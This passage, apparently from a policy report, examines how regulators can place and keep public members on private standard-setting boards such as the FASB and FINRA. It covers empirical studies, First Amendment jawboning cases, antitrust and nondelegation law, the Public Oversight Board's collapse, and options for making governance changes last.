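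Dolan and Urban, who studied 1960 to 1977, found that boards with more outsiders disciplined doctors more often. Their results may differ from Law and Hansen's because the first outsider on a board makes more difference than the third, and by 1993 only six of the boards in Law and Hansen's data had no outsiders. This is only a guess, since the two studies also used different methods and measures of discipline.

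An article on medical boards, *Public Members*, gives an example of how outsiders might matter. A Virginia board was considering a doctor whose patients had received too little pain medication. The physicians at first thought the mistake was not terrible, but the public members were appalled. Leming, a board member, said that the non-doctors often brought the others back to "this planet called Earth". He helped persuade the legislature to increase the public seats from two of 17 to four of 18 in 2001. This is one man's recollection, but a count of split votes would not capture this kind of persuasion.

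*Privatizing Professional Licensing Boards* (1999), a study of legal and medical boards in Georgia, California and Massachusetts, was more sceptical. It called the appointment of citizen members a "cosmetic change" that might make the public more accepting of the boards without necessarily serving the public's interests.

Slivinski (2020), in *A Cosmetology Board Capture Index*, ranked the states' cosmetology boards by how many seats belonged to licence holders, cosmetology schools and the public. In the eight states where the industry was most dominant, meeting the requirements for a licence took 50 days longer than the national average. Slivinski called this preliminary evidence. It is weak evidence that the boards caused the longer requirements, because many boards don't set them, and a legislature that gives in to the trade could easily create both long training requirements and a board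 dominated by the industry.

#### Backgrounds of FASB members

The closest evidence on accounting concerns members' earlier careers rather than public seats. Allen and Ramanna (2013), in *Towards an Understanding of the Role of Standard Setters in Standard Setting*, examined 149 standards that the FASB proposed between 1973 and 2007. They used 908 comment letters from the largest audit firms to score whether each proposal would make accounts more relevant (more useful for decisions) or less reliable (less dependable as a record). They then compared the scores with the backgrounds of the 39 people who had served on the FASB and the 41 who had been SEC commissioners.

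When more FASB members came from investment banking or fund management, the auditors tended to see the draft standards as more relevant and less reliable. A one-standard-deviation rise in these members' share of the board raised the scores for relevance and lost reliability by 73% and 74% of their averages, which were low because most letters scored zero. The pattern arose partly because boards with more of these members tended to propose fair-value accounting, which records assets at estimates of current market price. Allen and Ramanna found no such effect for former auditors.

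The main results held when each individual was left out of the analysis in turn. Two research assistants also scored the drafts separately, and their scores gave similar results for financial backgrounds. But the FASB had no members from finance until about the mid-1990s, and by 2007 people from finance held almost 30% of the seats. The finance industry grew over the same period, which could have led to both the appointments and the demand for fair values.

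The study still gives a regulator good reason to care who chooses the technical board. It also suggests being careful about treating investors as a neutral public. A former fund manager may have a strong preference for market prices that a depositor or a taxpayer has no reason to share.

Giving investors seats does not guarantee that they will be satisfied. Thomson Reuters' *Group says accounting standard setter is ignoring investor views* reported a complaint that the FASB had spent seven years mainly on simplifying its rules. At the time, seven of the FAF's 18 trustees and two of the FASB's seven members had investor backgrounds, so neither group could win a majority vote without support from others.

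### How to tell whether the seats are only nominal

Before the new members arrive, a regulator should decide what to measure and collect the body's records for the previous two or three years. Without those records, it can't tell a change in behaviour from what the body would have done anyway.

The regulator can start by counting how often public and industry members vote differently, and how often the public members' votes decide the result. Suppose the board of 16 approves a candidate by 11 votes to five, with seven public and four industry trustees in favour. The eight industry trustees split evenly, so the public trustees decide the result. A long run of unanimous votes is harder to interpret, because public members may be following the industry or may be winning the argument before the vote. Minutes that record members' first positions would help the regulator tell which.

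To see whether public members influence the agenda, the regulator can list the items they proposed and record how many the body took up and how long each took to reach a draft. It can also compare drafts with final standards and note who asked for each change. If the body often accepts changes from funders and hardly ever from anyone else, the new seats have probably not altered whose views count. But funders may write better comments, so the regulator should also read a sample of the rejected ones.

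Public comments don't always change the outcome, even when most of them take the same side. In 2008 the FAF consulted on reducing the FASB from seven members to five. Most of the 59 letters opposed the cut, but 11 of the 13 trustees voted for it, according to CFO's *Can Bob Herz Make the Trains Run on Time* (2008). Trustees are entitled to disagree with letter writers, many of whom may have interests of their own. Outsiders could judge whether the trustees had considered the objections if the trustees published an explanation.

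Some warning signs are easy to see. Public seats stay empty for months, or their holders rarely attend. Public members sit on the main board but not on the committee that controls appointments or the agenda. They receive papers too late to read them, or leave for jobs with the funders. Seats may stay empty even when the law requires public members. The Badger Institute's *Wisconsin licensing boards are routinely in violation of law requiring public representation* found widespread breaches there, though the institute favours looser licensing rules.

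Outsiders can't check most of this if the body meets in private. InvestmentNews' *Finra's Board of Governors lacks transparency, critics say* (2018) reported that FINRA's board met behind closed doors and afterwards released a video briefly describing the discussion. The regulator should therefore use the original agreement to require the body to publish attendance records, individual votes and the reasons for rejecting proposals, because a body whose public seats are only nominal will have little incentive to publish them later.

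## Keeping the pressure lawful

A US regulator may criticise a private standard setter and ask it to appoint different people, but the law restricts what the regulator can threaten if the standard setter refuses. Most of the restrictions come from the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, and from administrative law, which governs how agencies use their powers.

The First Amendment is relevant because standard setters mostly produce text. The FASB, for example, sets standards, publishes its reasoning and answers its critics. A regulator that presses for new trustees could be trying to change what the board writes.

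### How the courts define coercion

In 1956 Rhode Island created a Commission to Encourage Morality in Youth. It could investigate and recommend prosecutions, but it couldn't ban a book or prosecute anyone. According to the Supreme Court's *Bantam Books, Inc. v. Sullivan* (1963), the commission sent at least 35 notices to Max Silverstein & Sons, the wholesaler for four New York paperback publishers in most of the state. Each notice listed "objectionable" publications and asked for cooperation. The commission usually mentioned its duty to recommend prosecutions, and it told Silverstein that the police had the lists. A police officer would then visit to ask what he had done. Silverstein stopped taking orders for the listed titles and collected unsold copies from shops.

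The publishers sued, and Rhode Island argued that the commission only gave advice, which Silverstein could legally ignore. The Court replied that people do not lightly disregard officials' "thinly veiled threats" of prosecution. It held that the notices were a form of censorship without the usual safeguards, since publishers had no hearing and no court reviewed the lists. The state's attorney general conceded that several of the listed books were not legally obscene.

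The Court left officials some room to consult a distributor privately if they genuinely want to help him comply with a valid law. An agency can make a similar argument when it explains its existing conditions for recognition to a standard setter, but the argument is much weaker if the agency invented the conditions for the occasion.

The Court returned to the subject in 2024, in a case about Maria Vullo, who had headed the New York Department of Financial Services, which regulates insurers and banks. In 2017 she began investigating insurance that the National Rifle Association (NRA), the gun-rights group, offered its members. One policy unlawfully covered intentional criminal acts. In February 2018 a gunman murdered 17 people at a Florida school. Later that month Vullo met executives of Lloyd's of London, which underwrote many of the NRA's policies.

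The NRA alleged that at the meeting Vullo raised technical violations unrelated to the NRA and said she would be less interested in them if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. In April she sent insurers and banks letters encouraging them to review any ties to the NRA. Lloyd's cut its ties in May and later agreed to pay a $5 million fine.

In *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024), all nine Supreme Court justices agreed that the NRA's allegations, if true, described a First Amendment violation. A plaintiff has to show conduct that a reasonable person could understand, in context, as a threat of adverse government action meant to punish or suppress the plaintiff's speech. Lower courts had looked at the official's tone and regulatory authority, whether the recipient felt threatened, and whether the official mentioned bad consequences. The Supreme Court accepted these factors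 as a guide, but not as a complete test.

The Court also held that an offer to overlook violations can be as coercive as a threat to pursue them. The violations were real, and Vullo could enforce the insurance laws, but not in order to suppress the NRA's views.

Lakier (2026), in *Enforcing the First Amendment in an Era of Jawboning*, argues that the ruling settles a long disagreement about jawboning, which is informal government pressure on private companies. Some courts had asked whether the official intended to suppress speech, while others had required a threat so strong that the target could not reasonably resist it. Lakier reads the ruling as making intent decisive, even if the threat is weak or the target ignores it.

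The justices said their ruling broke no new ground, and Lakier accepts that lower courts may read it more narrowly than she does. A regulator would still be wise to assume she is right, because it can easily avoid writing a letter that would be lawful only if judges found the threat too weak to count as coercion.

The NRA's victory brought it no damages from Vullo. In *Nat'l Rifle Ass'n of Am. v. Vullo* (2025), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, gave her qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless existing law clearly prohibited what they did. Earlier cases had involved pressure on expressive activity such as publishing, not on underwriting, according to Insurance Business' *NRA loses First Amendment appeal as court shields NY regulator*. SCOTUSblog's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* reports that the Supreme Court declined to hear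 the NRA's second appeal on 23 February 2026. An official who made a similar threat now would have a much weaker claim to immunity, because the 2024 ruling is now a precedent.

### Applying the test to a demand for board seats

In both cases, officials pressed a business to stop helping someone else speak. A regulator that writes to a standard setter is pressing the speaker itself to accept new board members rather than to stop speaking.

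Levitt's letter of April 1996 plainly contained a threat, so whether it would pass the modern test depends on his purpose. He wanted trustees without conflicts of interest and did not ask the FASB to change a standard. His earlier complaint about the derivatives project concerned delay more than content. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson's separate opinion in *Vullo* would also help him. She wrote that coercion alone does not violate the First Amendment, because enforcing any law involves coercion. In her view, a court must also determine how the coercion harmed someone's speech.

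A standard setter could reply that nobody can separate who sits on its board from what the board publishes. The evidence on FASB members' backgrounds gives this argument some support. The argument would be much stronger if the agency's emails showed officials complaining about a particular standard or about the body's lobbying. The body could also invoke the freedom of private groups to choose their own members, which the Supreme Court upheld for the Boy Scouts in 2000. This second argument seems less persuasive from an organisation that presents its work as neutral technical judgement and could still publish whatever it liked without official recognition.

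The government has considerable freedom to choose whose standards it relies on, but it can't attach any condition it likes to a benefit. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that groups receiving federal money to fight AIDS had to adopt a policy opposing prostitution, because the condition reached beyond the funded work. By analogy, when an agency sets conditions for recognising standards, it can more safely require independent trustees than a promise to stop criticising the agency.

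Suppose an agency recognises a private body's safety standards. It writes to the body that it will consult the public on whether to continue the recognition unless most of the trustees are independent of the funders within six months. The agency has the power to withdraw or continue recognition, that power concerns the standards, and the body can argue its case in the consultation.

Suppose the agency's chairman instead calls the two largest funders. He mentions that his staff have found late filings in an unrelated part of their business, and says he would be less interested in the filings if the funders supported new trustees. This closely resembles what the NRA alleged. If he wants to change what the body publishes, the offer is probably unconstitutional. If he cares only about conflicts of interest, the First Amendment claim is weaker, but he is still using his enforcement powers for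 a purpose unrelated to the law he enforces.

Naming a relevant power is not enough to make the letter lawful, since Vullo had direct authority over the insurers. Lawfare describes a pattern of "governance by shakedown", in which officials use a nominal legal ground to threaten one target and then offer relief in exchange for concessions. Because ordinary policymaking applies broadly, a letter to a single standard setter will always look a little like a shakedown. The agency can make it look less like one by publishing conditions that would apply to any body seeking recognition, as Congress did for accounting in 2002.

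### Whether agencies should make such threats

Constitutional law gives agencies wide latitude to threaten a standard setter when they are not trying to suppress anyone's speech. Administrative lawyers disagree about whether agencies should make such threats.

In a 1997 article, law professor Lars Noah called it "arm-twisting" when an agency threatens a penalty or withholds a benefit to get a company to "volunteer" something the agency couldn't order. He worried that agencies could use such bargaining to escape the limits Congress sets on what they may demand. His description fits Levitt's request for a veto over trustees well, and Cox raised much the same objection in 1996.

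The Regulatory Transparency Project's *Regulating in the Shadows* makes a related complaint, that officials can use the threat of regulation to impose their preferences without oversight. The practice appears to be spreading. The Petrie-Flom Center (2026) argues that recent federal agreements with universities and law firms are part of a broader shift towards government by negotiation. Traditionally, it argues, people asked only whether an agency had legal authority for what it wanted.

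Wu (2011), in *Agency Threats*, defended agencies' use of threats in fast-changing industries. An agency that makes a formal rule about a new technology may get the facts wrong and leave the industry with a bad rule for years. If it does nothing, the public has no influence while the industry takes shape. Wu thought a warning letter or a speech could be better than either. He found threats much harder to justify in settled industries.

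One of his examples was a 2004 speech by Michael Powell, chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), who urged internet providers to respect four freedoms for their users. The next year the FCC investigated Madison River, a small telephone company accused of blocking internet calls. The company paid $15,000 to end the investigation, without admitting wrongdoing.

Brito (2014), in *"Agency Threats" and the Rule of Law*, objected that the FCC had enforced a speech as if it were law, and noted that courts later found the agency lacked authority for this type of rule. He also thought Wu had offered a false choice, because an agency that lacks facts can hold workshops, publish a notice of inquiry, or start a rulemaking and abandon it later.

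Brito makes the stronger argument about fact-finding. But harmful conduct can continue during an inquiry, and Wu's case for threats is strongest when the harm would be hard to reverse.

Wu's argument applies imperfectly to board seats. He worried about rules that outlast the facts they were based on, and a new board can last just as long. But an agency that doesn't know which rule is right may reasonably try to improve the group that will choose it. By Wu's test, Levitt's letter was hard to justify because corporate accounting was not a new industry, although derivatives were changing quickly.

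Brito's alternative also suggests a compromise. An agency can publish a notice and ask in it whether a body's governance is good enough for its standards to deserve recognition. This puts pressure on the body and gives everyone else a chance to comment. The SEC's 2000 consultation on the IASC's restructuring worked roughly this way.

### Why so few of these demands reach a court

A standard setter that thinks a regulator's demand is unlawful usually can't challenge the demand letter alone in court. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, federal courts generally review only final agency action. *Bennett v. Spear* (1997) held that an action is final only if the agency has finished making its decision and the decision has legal consequences. When an official writes that an agency may amend a policy, the letter meets neither condition.

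A court can review the agency's action if the agency acts after a standard setter refuses its demands, but by then the standard setter has lost its recognition or is fighting a new rule. A standard setter that gives in has little reason to sue. The FAF's trustees settled in 11 weeks, so no judge considered whether Levitt had exceeded his powers.

Targets also have to deal with the same officials again. In *Bantam Books*, the Supreme Court allowed the publishers to sue partly because a wholesaler who loses a few titles has little reason to go to court. But outsiders don't always have standing, which requires a sufficient link between their injury and the conduct they challenge. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Court dismissed a case about federal pressure on social media companies because the plaintiffs lacked standing. An investor who disliked a private deal over trustees would probably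 lack it too.

Lakier concludes that courts alone can't police informal pressure and that the other branches of government should help. An agency tempted to ignore the law because lawsuits are rare would be taking a risk. Its letters and emails can become public years later, and a standard setter that refuses its demands has a strong reason to sue once the agency acts.

### When a private body becomes part of the government

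A regulator that wins too much control creates a different legal problem, because it can expose a standard setter's decisions to constitutional challenge. The Constitution generally restricts only the government, so a private standard setter may dismiss a board member for her opinions without violating the First Amendment. Under the state-action doctrine, however, courts apply constitutional limits to a private body if the government is responsible for its conduct. The Supreme Court explained in *Blum v. Yaretsky* (1982) that the government can be responsible for a private decision when officials coerce it or encourage it so strongly that the choice is really theirs. If an agency pressed a standard setter to remove a board member because of her views, she might therefore have a constitutional claim.

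Government control over appointments can help make a body part of the government for First Amendment purposes. In 1995 the Court held that Amtrak, the passenger railway, met that description because Congress had created it by special law to pursue public goals and the government kept permanent authority to appoint a majority of its directors. In 2019 the Court treated the operator of Manhattan's public-access television channels as private, although a city official could appoint two of its 13 directors.

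The FAF would probably have remained private even if Levitt had won his veto, because no statute created it and he did not ask to appoint a majority himself. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects auditors, is under more government control. Congress created it in 2002 as a private non-profit corporation, but the SEC appoints all its members. In a 2010 Supreme Court case about its structure, both sides agreed that it was part of the government for constitutional purposes, and the Court struck down the rules protecting its members from removal.

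#### Delegating power to private groups

The private nondelegation doctrine, which Alpine Securities used against FINRA, deals with the reverse problem of too little government control. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let large coal producers and miners set wages and hours for their competitors. Four years later it upheld a revised scheme in which the industry proposed prices and a federal agency decided on them.

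The Court applied similar reasoning in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, decided 6–3 in June 2025. Telephone companies pay into a fund that subsidises service for poor and rural customers, and a private company helps the FCC calculate the payments. The majority found no unlawful delegation because the company was subordinate to the FCC, which could reject or change its figures. Justice Jackson added that she doubted whether a separate doctrine about private delegation exists.

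Alpine had more success. In November 2024 the appeals court barred FINRA from expelling the firm before the SEC could review the decision, but it refused to halt the rest of the disciplinary case. The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal in June 2025.

The FASB is in a safer position than FINRA. It can't fine or expel anyone, and the SEC can overrule its standards. An agency that recognises private standards should keep the power to overrule them and use it occasionally, because a court may give little weight to a power the agency has never used.

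Agency control over the standards helps with the delegation problem, but control over the board increases the risk that the body becomes part of the government. The safest arrangement gives the agency the final decision on recognition and leaves appointments to the body. Levitt and Cook settled on roughly this, with the SEC having a right to be consulted.

### Competition law

Even a clearly private body has to worry about competition law, because its members may use a standard to shut out rivals. *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head* (1988) arose from the US National Electrical Code, which many states and cities adopt as law. In 1980 the association that writes the code considered a proposal to allow plastic conduit, tubing that protects electrical wires in buildings. Makers of steel conduit recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal at the annual meeting,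 where it failed by 394 votes to 390.

Indian Head, which made plastic conduit, sued Allied Tube, the largest steel conduit producer. A jury awarded Indian Head $3.8 million, which antitrust law triples. Allied argued that it had been lobbying the governments that adopt the code, and lobbying is generally exempt from antitrust law. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because Allied had used its economic power within a private association. Allied was liable even though the steel companies had followed the association's rules when they packed the meeting.

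The Court accepted that private standards can benefit competition if they are based on expert judgement and on procedures that keep interested members from biasing the result. A standard setter therefore has its own reason to want public members, who make it easier to argue that no group of competitors controlled the outcome. They don't guarantee protection, since two public members couldn't have stopped 230 new voters. The 2004 law that limits damages against standards bodies does not cover the companies taking part, so the funders have a particular reason to want sound procedures.

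A regulator's approval doesn't protect the companies. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that oil companies could not defend a price-fixing scheme by showing that federal officials had known of it and tacitly approved it. A regulator should therefore ask a standard setter to change its board and voting rules, but should not encourage rivals to agree on prices, output or release dates. The same caution applies to rival AI developers that write safety rules together.

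### What *Trump v. Slaughter* changes

When Levitt wrote to the FAF, most people regarded the SEC as independent of the president. Its founding statute does not mention removal, but courts had assumed that the president could dismiss commissioners only for good cause. In June 2026 the Supreme Court held that Congress could not give this protection to members of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer and competition law. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can now probably dismiss members of dozens of similar agencies without cause. In a separate case the same day, the Court upheld the protection for Federal Reserve governors.

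The ruling took away none of the SEC's powers over accounting standards, so its chairman could still send a letter like Levitt's. The recipients would find the threat more believable than Levitt's if the president supported it, but a president who didn't could order the agency to drop the matter or dismiss the chairman.

The president's remarks could also become evidence of the agency's purpose. In *Vullo* the Supreme Court treated a tweet by New York's governor as part of the context for Vullo's letters. If a president publicly attacked a standard setter's views a week before an agency demanded new trustees, a court might well doubt that the agency cared only about conflicts of interest.

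The ruling also strengthens the case against giving an agency a veto over appointments. In 1996 Cook feared that a veto would put the FAF under the SEC's control. An SEC veto today could in practice give the White House a say over who writes accounting standards. An agency that wants public members for the sake of independence should therefore prefer consultation or a monitoring board that includes several authorities.

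*Slaughter* may also cause problems for self-regulatory organisations. According to the Congressional Research Service, the majority held that an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a mandate from Congress against private parties, and that the president must control such power. If judges extended this reasoning to FINRA, private directors' control of it would be hard to defend. The Court did not address private bodies, and the argument is much weaker against a body that only writes standards.

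### Britain and the European Union

British courts put more weight on whether officials used a power for its proper purpose. In the 1980s the London borough of Lewisham boycotted Shell's products, partly to press the Shell group to leave South Africa. The High Court held the boycott unlawful because Shell had broken no law and the council could not use its purchasing to punish the company. A British authority that stopped buying certified products to win board seats could face a similar challenge, unless a statute allowed it to consider how the standard setter was governed.

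British courts may review a private body's decisions without treating it as part of the government. In 1986 the Court of Appeal held that it could review the decisions of the Takeover Panel, which then policed company takeovers without statutory power. The court reasoned that the panel performed a public function within a system the government supported. Courts later applied similar reasoning to the Advertising Standards Authority. More official backing can therefore give a private body more legal duties, even if no minister appoints its board.

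The EU's Court of Justice held in 2016 that standards whose references are published in the Official Journal form part of EU law. EU courts can therefore interpret standards written by private committees, whereas US judges usually encounter such standards through an agency's rule, a contract or a negligence claim.

### A checklist for the letter

An official at a US agency could check a draft against the following points before sending it:

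- Identify the legal power the agency would use and where it comes from. Don't hint at powers that belong to someone else.
- Use only a power connected with the body's standards. Leave the funders' unrelated violations out of it, and don't offer to overlook them.
- Base the request on conflicts of interest, funding and voting rules. If officials dislike a particular standard, they should say so separately, through the body's ordinary comment process.
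- Set conditions that any body seeking the same recognition would have to meet.
- Make the next step a public consultation or a proposed rule, and leave its result open.
- Ask for notice of appointments and a chance to object, but let the body make the final choice.
- Have a competition lawyer confirm that the request does not require rivals to agree on prices, output or product releases.
- If the agency is a commission, ask the commissioners to vote on the letter before the chairman promises action in their name.
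- Publish the letter and the reply, and keep a record of every meeting and call about them.

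## Withstanding pushback and making the change last

Public members can lose their influence after they take their seats. Funders can refuse to pay for work they dislike, and politicians can pressure the standard setter directly or through its regulator. A new agency head may also neglect whatever the previous one negotiated.

### When the funders stop paying

The Public Oversight Board (POB) supervised US auditors' self-regulation from 1977 to 2002. The AICPA created it, in consultation with the SEC, after congressional hearings on corporate bribery and bankruptcies had raised the prospect of legislation. Firms that audited public companies joined a special section of the AICPA and reviewed one another's quality controls, and the POB oversaw the reviews.

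On paper, the POB had a stronger position than Levitt sought for the FAF's public trustees in 1996. All five of its members were public members, although some had once been partners in large audit firms. According to the Public Oversight Board's *Final Annual Report 2001* (2002), it could choose its own members and set its own budget. But its money came from dues paid by the firms it supervised.

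The SEC tested this arrangement after a scandal at PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC). Auditors may not own shares in the companies they audit, and a special review for the SEC found more than 8,000 violations of the investment rules at the firm. CFO reported that PwC's staff or their relatives had held investments in half of the firm's audit clients. In December 1999 the SEC's chief accountant, Lynn Turner, asked the POB to check whether the other large firms had followed the rules.

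Some firms objected to having anyone examine their past. KPMG's chairman, Stephen Butler, said he would happily show the POB his firm's new monitoring system but saw "absolutely no value" in going back over years of investments. The Financial Executives Institute, which had tried to weaken the FASB in 1996, also wrote to Turner on 1 May 2000 to demand an end to historical reviews.

Two days later Brumbeloe (2000), the director of the AICPA section, told the POB that the section would not pay any invoice that included charges for the special reviews. It would pay only after the section and the POB had decided to go ahead with the reviews and all parties had agreed on a work plan. He also put off the POB's request for a firm to volunteer to help revise the plan.

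Brumbeloe later said that he had meant to suspend the work until everyone agreed on its scope, not to cut off the money. Funders can reasonably ask what an expensive review will cover, but the section consisted of audit firms, including those facing review, so his condition let firms block a review of themselves by refusing to agree on its scope.

The refusal to pay did not last long. Levitt made the letter public in a speech on 10 May and called it a significant setback to self-regulation. Dingell offered him support in Congress. The firms did not stay united. Consulting Magazine's *Auditor Independence* (2008) quotes PwC's chief executive, James Schiro, as promising to pay his firm's share and urging the others to do the same. PwC had already gone through such a review, so it had little to lose if its competitors had to as well. An AICPA official soon told the trade press that the section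 had fully restored the funding, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *SEC Renews Push for More Oversight of Auditors* (2000).

Even so, the POB never carried out the reviews. In June the five largest firms agreed with the SEC on a narrower version, covering at least the nine months to 31 March 2000. The POB complained of a "singular lack of progress" over the following 21 months. It had reason to blame the firms, but nobody disputes that the reviews did not happen. Publicity had restored the funding within weeks, but it did much less against slow negotiations, where Levitt had no single refusal to denounce.

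#### The budget ceiling

The firms also won a lasting limit on the POB's spending. In August 2000, a panel that the POB had set up at the SEC's request recommended a formal charter that would give the POB sole authority over its budget and require the profession to fund it. But the charter that took effect in February 2001 capped the budget at $5.2 million a year, adjusted for inflation.

The POB told the GAO that the AICPA and one or more of the five largest firms had come up with the cap. The SEC's former chief accountant said that Levitt, then the SEC chairman, had accepted it to get the firms to sign. The POB's chairman did not support it.

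The cap was more than 50% above the POB's regular spending, but in the 2000 financial year, special studies and other one-off costs took the budget to within about $700,000 of it. The cap therefore left room for routine supervision but much less for unexpected investigations, which the firms had just resisted. The POB could ask for more money, but the AICPA's board and the section's executive committee would decide whether to grant it.

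The panel had also wanted the POB to approve appointments to the committees it oversaw, including the board that wrote auditing standards. The AICPA instead gave the POB a right to be consulted, with a somewhat stronger say over who chaired the two main committees. The POB expected consultation to produce the same results as approval, but it closed before anyone could test this.

#### How the board ended

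Charles Bowsher, whom the FAF had planned to invite onto its board in 1996, chaired the POB from 1999. In January 2002, a few weeks after the energy company Enron collapsed, the SEC's new chairman, Harvey Pitt, announced a plan for a different, privately funded oversight body with a majority of public members. He had discussed it with the AICPA and the largest firms, but not with the POB. Bowsher (2002) wrote that the leaders of the AICPA and its section had given the POB only an oral outline shortly before the announcement.

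The POB's members voted unanimously on 20 January to disband. Bowsher compared this to an auditor resigning from a client when he can no longer do his job. Pitt (2002) urged them to reconsider, saying they had misunderstood him and that he wanted to strengthen the board and make it independent of the AICPA. According to CFO, Pitt agreed with the POB that the AICPA's funding compromised the board's objectivity. But he had negotiated the future of public oversight with the firms and left out the public's representatives.

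The POB closed on 1 May. Later that year the SEC listed the board's "ineffectiveness" among the reasons for reform. This was accurate but a little unfair, because the SEC had agreed to the budget cap and then excluded the board from the talks.

A regulator that wants its public members to stay in place through a funding dispute should settle the terms of payment before they start work. Contributions should be due in advance, and the firms under investigation should have no say over individual invoices. A reserve worth a year's spending would also help. The regulator should set a deadline for any review it requests and be ready to do the review itself if it isn't finished by then. In 2000 the SEC had investigative powers over auditors that the POB lacked, including the power to demand documents.

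### Fair value and the financial crisis

Banks' accounting became a political issue in 2008. A 2006 FASB standard, Statement 157, set rules for measuring fair value, which is roughly the price an asset would fetch in an orderly sale. When the market for mortgage securities froze, banks had to record large losses on assets they did not want to sell. They argued that the few available prices came from forced sales and that the write-downs were using up their capital. Investors worried that any change to the rules would let banks hide real losses.

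Banks and their allies asked Congress to use the bank rescue law of October 2008 to suspend the standard. The FAF's trustees wrote to the chairman of the House Financial Services Committee on 2 October to oppose this. Congress left the standard in place, but it ordered a study and confirmed that the SEC had the power to suspend the standard.

The FASB then issued guidance on valuing assets in inactive markets. It worked quickly but held two public meetings and considered more than 100 comment letters. Some financial firms still appealed to the SEC to override the new guidance and halt other projects involving fair value.

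The Financial Accounting Foundation (2008) responded on 27 October with a letter to the SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, who as a congressman had warned Levitt not to exceed the SEC's powers over the trustees. The trustees urged Cox not to overturn a standard under political pressure and said that SEC oversight had helped to shield the FASB from politicians. They took no position on how to value mortgage securities. Levitt had complained in 1996 that the trustees would not defend the board in public, but this time they did so within weeks of an attack. The SEC's study, published in December, recommended against suspending the standard.

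The defence held until March 2009, when members of a House subcommittee told the FASB's chairman, Robert Herz, that Congress would act if the board did not. On 2 April the FASB gave companies more freedom to use their own estimates when markets were inactive and let them keep some losses on securities out of their reported earnings.

The IASB gave way sooner. Its standards bind EU companies only after the EU endorses them, and the EU can leave out parts it dislikes, as it did in 2004 with the standard on financial instruments. In October 2008, European finance ministers demanded that their banks have the same freedom as American ones to reclassify assets, and the European Commission prepared to change the rule on its own. On 13 October, the IASB amended the standard without publishing a draft for comment, a step its trustees had agreed to let it skip.

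Banks could now move some assets out of the categories that required fair value and backdate the move to 1 July. Deutsche Bank avoided about €845 million of write-downs in its third-quarter results this way. Nobody outside the IASB had a chance to comment on the new rule. The IASB could argue that it was only removing a difference from US rules, which already allowed such moves in rare cases. That may justify the rule, but it does not explain the lack of consultation.

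### Does influence over appointments let politicians in?

Critics of the SEC's role in choosing FASB members fear that it gives politicians a way to influence standards. Edward Trott, then an FASB member, told CFO in 2007 that a formal role for the SEC could lead to political tinkering by the agency or Congress. Edmund Jenkins, a former FASB chairman, had a similar worry because Congress oversees the SEC. Damon Silvers, a lawyer for the AFL-CIO trade union federation, did not want the SEC "holding the hand that holds the pen".

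An agency that is supposed to protect a standard setter can instead pass on outside pressure. In 1994 Congress put heavy pressure on the FASB over a proposal to make companies record stock options as an expense. SEC chairman Arthur Levitt urged the board to back down, and it did. He later called his intervention the biggest mistake of his time at the SEC.

In 1994, 2008 and 2009, politicians did not need any influence over appointments to put pressure on standard setters. Congress could threaten legislation, and the EU could decline to endorse a standard. Keeping the SEC away from the list of candidates would not have stopped either. Dennis Beresford, who chaired the FASB during the stock-option fight, did not think the 2007 arrangement harmed the board's independence. He counted only two occasions between 1973 and 2007 when the SEC had interfered with the board's rules. One was in 1979,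 when the SEC let oil and gas companies choose between two accounting methods.

Influence over appointments could still do harm that a count of overturned standards would miss. An agency that prefers lenient rules can recommend lenient candidates, and after a few years it will have little to overturn. The danger has grown since the Supreme Court's 2026 ruling on removals, because the president can now probably dismiss the commissioners who comment on candidates. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI policy group Fathom, thinks the change is smaller than it looks. He argues in *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn’t need one* that commissioners always faced real risks if they defied a president. That is probably right, though a commissioner who can lose the job for one decision has more to fear than one who can only be denied reappointment.

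Defenders of a regulator's role reply that the alternative is dependence on the funders, and the POB's history supports them. The board chose its own members, and no agency could veto them, yet the firms still delayed its most important investigation until the board closed. Pressure from funders can also be harder to see than a bill in Congress, which has sponsors and a text. The letter refusing to pay the POB became public only because the SEC's chairman read out its contents.

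A right to be consulted seems worth having. It adds fairly little to the power politicians already hold, and it gives someone outside the industry a reason to look closely at each candidate. A veto adds much more political risk. The regulator could reduce the remaining risk by publishing each year how many candidates it objected to and on what kinds of grounds. It would not have to name the unsuccessful candidates, who have done nothing wrong.

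### Four ways to fix a change in place

A regulator can try to protect a new arrangement in the body's own by-laws, a written protocol, a statute or a monitoring board.

| Method | What it can secure | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| By-laws or a charter | Seats, voting rules and duties to publish | The body itself, sometimes with its sponsors |
| Written protocol | Notice of appointments and a chance to object | Either side, by ignoring it |
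| Statutory recognition and funding | Conditions for recognition and a compulsory fee | The legislature, and partly the regulator |
| Monitoring board | A say for several public authorities in appointments | Its members and the standard setter, by agreeing on a new structure |

#### By-laws

By-laws are the easiest safeguard to obtain because the standard setter can adopt them without outside help, but it can change them the same way. The 1996 settlement gave the sponsors of the Financial Accounting Foundation (FAF) fewer seats and the public more. In 2008 the trustees rewrote several of the FAF's rules and ended the sponsors' role in appointments. That change arguably made the FAF more independent, but nobody outside the FAF could have prevented one that hurt the public.

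The constitution of the IFRS Foundation, which oversees the IASB, is easier for outsiders to watch. In August 2026 its trustees proposed amendments and gave the public until 16 November to comment. Among other changes, the IFRS Foundation (2026) plans to shrink its two standard-setting boards gradually as members' terms end, so that it can afford them. A smaller board may be sensible, but it leaves fewer places for people from outside the industry. A regulator should ask for a rule that any amendment affecting public seats must have the support of most public members.

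#### A written protocol

The SEC's influence over appointments at first depended on custom. By Pitt's account, the FAF called the SEC in late 2001 to say it had chosen a new FASB chairman. The candidate, according to CFO, was probably Michael Crooch, who had left Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, more than a year before the firm shredded Enron documents. Pitt recalled telling the FAF there was "no way" the SEC would approve the choice. The SEC had no right of approval, but four months later the FAF named Herz instead.

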